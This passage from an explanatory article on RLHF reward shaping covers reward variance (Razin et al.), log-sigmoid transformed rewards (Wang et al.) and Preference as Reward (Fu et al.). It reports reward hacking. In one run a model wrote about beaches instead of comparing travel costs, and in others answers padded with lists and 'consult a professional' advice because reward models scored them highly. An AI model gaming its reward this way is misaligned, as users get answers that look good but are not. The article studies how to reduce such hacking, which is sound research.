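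To test this against a known measure of true quality, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of human judgement. They trained five reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia, the 2.8-billion-parameter language model they would later train with these reward models. They made a sixth by shrinking the differences between ArmoRM's scores without changing the ranking. They normalised all the scores to a common scale before comparing them.

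| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half the pairs from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| No pairs from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with shrunken differences | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with the shrunken scores improved true quality much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. In the first couple of passes through the data, some of the trained reward models even worked better than ArmoRM itself.

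After one pass, the improvement in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from only a handful of reward models, including one built to have perfect accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, true quality leveled off sooner with inaccurate reward models, and sometimes fell, as the language model learned to exploit their errors.

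A second experiment trained several language models with four public reward models, and which reward model worked best depended on the language model. Training with the highest-variance reward model always produced the largest increase in that reward model's own scores, but it was too inaccurate for the increase to produce the best answers.

Multiplying every score by a constant would raise the variance, but it didn't change the results in preliminary tests. Razin and colleagues explain that when the true gradient is small, noise from sampling only a few answers can dominate the estimate, and larger rewards amplify that noise along with the gradient. They suggest training reward models with larger margins instead, but they didn't test this.

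The main experiment used RLOO, a method that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide by it, which would enlarge small differences between scores. This could help when the differences are real, but it would also magnify the reward model's errors.

The choice of prompts also affects reward variance. *MMR1* (2025) proves that the expected improvement from a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance, and so samples high-variance prompts more often. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) adapts the prompts to the language model so that its answers keep getting different scores. This resembles replacing solved maths problems, except that the scores come from written grading criteria rather than a checker.

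### Flattening high scores on purpose

So far, flat rewards have mostly been a problem. But a reward model's scores are estimates, and the language model can learn to raise them without improving its answers, which is known as reward hacking. In one of Fu's runs, a user asked the model to compare the costs of travelling to the Caribbean and to Las Vegas. The model wrote at length about beaches and resorts and gave no comparison.

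Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, reduce the incentive to chase very high scores by training on

reward = log σ(r − r_ref)

where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of an answer that is already good enough. The slope of this reward is 1 − σ(r − r_ref), the same formula as the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss. Well below the reference, an extra point of score earns nearly a full point of reward. Five points above it, an extra point earns almost nothing.

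Suppose the reward model gives one answer a 99% chance of beating the reference and another a 99.9% chance. With a KL penalty weight of 1, training on the raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first by about 10, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by only 1.01. Both answers are very good if the scores are right, and the reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably.

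The transformation also helps when a model must satisfy two goals. If one answer has a 90% chance of beating the reference on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and another has a 99% chance on one and 45% on the other, their raw scores add up to almost the same total. Adding the transformed rewards instead favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8, because a very high score on one goal can no longer make up for a poor score on the other.

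Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 on conversations rated for helpfulness and harmlessness. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the estimated 85th percentile of scores for the starting model's answers to each prompt. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference.

At every distance from the starting model, two separate judge models preferred the answers from models trained on transformed rewards. Fewer of those answers had very low or very high scores. They were also less likely to be formatted as lists or to advise people to consult a professional, both of which the reward models scored highly.

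Applying the log-sigmoid without subtracting the reference made the model worse than training on raw scores, and subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference. If the reference is too low, the reward flattens while the answers are still poor, and if it's too high, the reward stays almost linear in the raw score, so the log-sigmoid has little effect.

### Rewards with limits at both ends

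The log-sigmoid has an upper limit but no lower one, so a very bad answer can still receive a large negative reward. Fu's method, Preference as Reward (PAR), limits both ends:

reward = σ(r − r_ref)

PAR compares the score of a new answer with the score of a reference answer from the starting model. The reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new answer would beat the reference, and it can be averaged over several reference answers. In effect, PAR replaces the score margin with a win probability, the same choice that caused slack moves in Go.

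| Score relative to the reference | Slope of the raw score | Slope of the log-sigmoid | Slope of PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The new model starts as a copy of the old one, so its first answers score close to the reference, where PAR is steepest. The reward flattens as the model improves.

Fu and colleagues used PPO to train Gemma 2 2B for one pass through a preference dataset, and compared different ways of changing the reward. The table gives the win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, adjusted for answer length, and the overall score out of 10 on MT-Bench. A language model judged both benchmarks.

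| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Raw score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% | 4.73 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

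A limit on the reward isn't enough by itself, because clipping also sets one and it failed completely. Clipping likely failed in part because its limits followed the running mean, so they rose as training raised the model's scores. PAR's reference came from the starting model and didn't rise during training.

The log-sigmoid's poor result seems to contradict Wang and colleagues, but the experiments used different models, data and KL penalties. Fu's penalty was weak (a weight of 0.005). The log-sigmoid also stays steep up to higher scores, because its reference was the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores instead of a typical score.

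These results compare the models at the end of training, after several had collapsed. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR barely improved the best model found at any point during a run. PAR mainly makes good performance last longer, so developers can be less precise about when to stop training. When the researchers extended training to two passes, PAR's win rate stayed high while those of the two closest competitors fell.

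PAR's advantage over raw scores varied in tests on other models and algorithms. Trained with A2C, an algorithm related to PPO, Gemma 2 2B finished with a win rate of about 74% with PAR and 40% with raw scores. Trained with GRPO, Llama 3.1 8B finished at 62% with PAR and 52% without it, though both win rates had declined during training. Qwen3-4B, also trained with GRPO, did slightly better with raw scores, at 84% against 81% with PAR.

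Fu and colleagues attribute much of PAR's benefit to its effect on the value network that PPO and A2C train alongside the language model. Very large rewards make the network's predictions unstable, the same problem that led DeepMind to clip rewards in Atari games. GRPO has no value network, which would explain why it gains less from PAR.

GRPO probably also cancels part of the flattening when it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Suppose half the answers in a group score 5 points above the reference and half score 8. PAR reduces the difference in their rewards from 3 to about 0.006, but GRPO gives them advantages of −1 and +1 with or without PAR. To keep the effect of a bounded reward, GRPO would need to drop this division.

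### The cost of a bounded reward

PAR slows reward hacking but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Fu and colleagues found that the reward model's predicted chance of beating the starting model matched the judge's win rate fairly well up to about 80%, then became unreliable. PAR's slope is still 64% of its maximum at a predicted 80% and 19% at 95%, so the language model keeps learning from scores in the range where the reward model is least reliable.

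Making the reward flatten sooner would reduce this risk, but it would also remove useful differences between good answers. Suppose the spread of a model's scores stays small and constant while their average rises from the reference to 5 points above it. The variance of the PAR reward then falls by a factor of about 1,400, and by Razin and colleagues' theorem, the lower limit on the time needed for further progress becomes about 11 times as high. This slowdown is an advantage if the reward model is no longer accurate at those scores, but if it is still accurate, the language model loses a chance to improve.

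Developers could restore the signal by replacing the reference with answers from the improved model. KataGo similarly moves the steep part of its score term to match the expected margin. But it trains its score predictions on finished games, where the rules determine the exact margin. A reward model has no such check, so moving the reference upwards could also restore the incentive to exploit the reward model's errors. New human comparisons of the improved model's answers would show whether higher scores still correspond to better answers.
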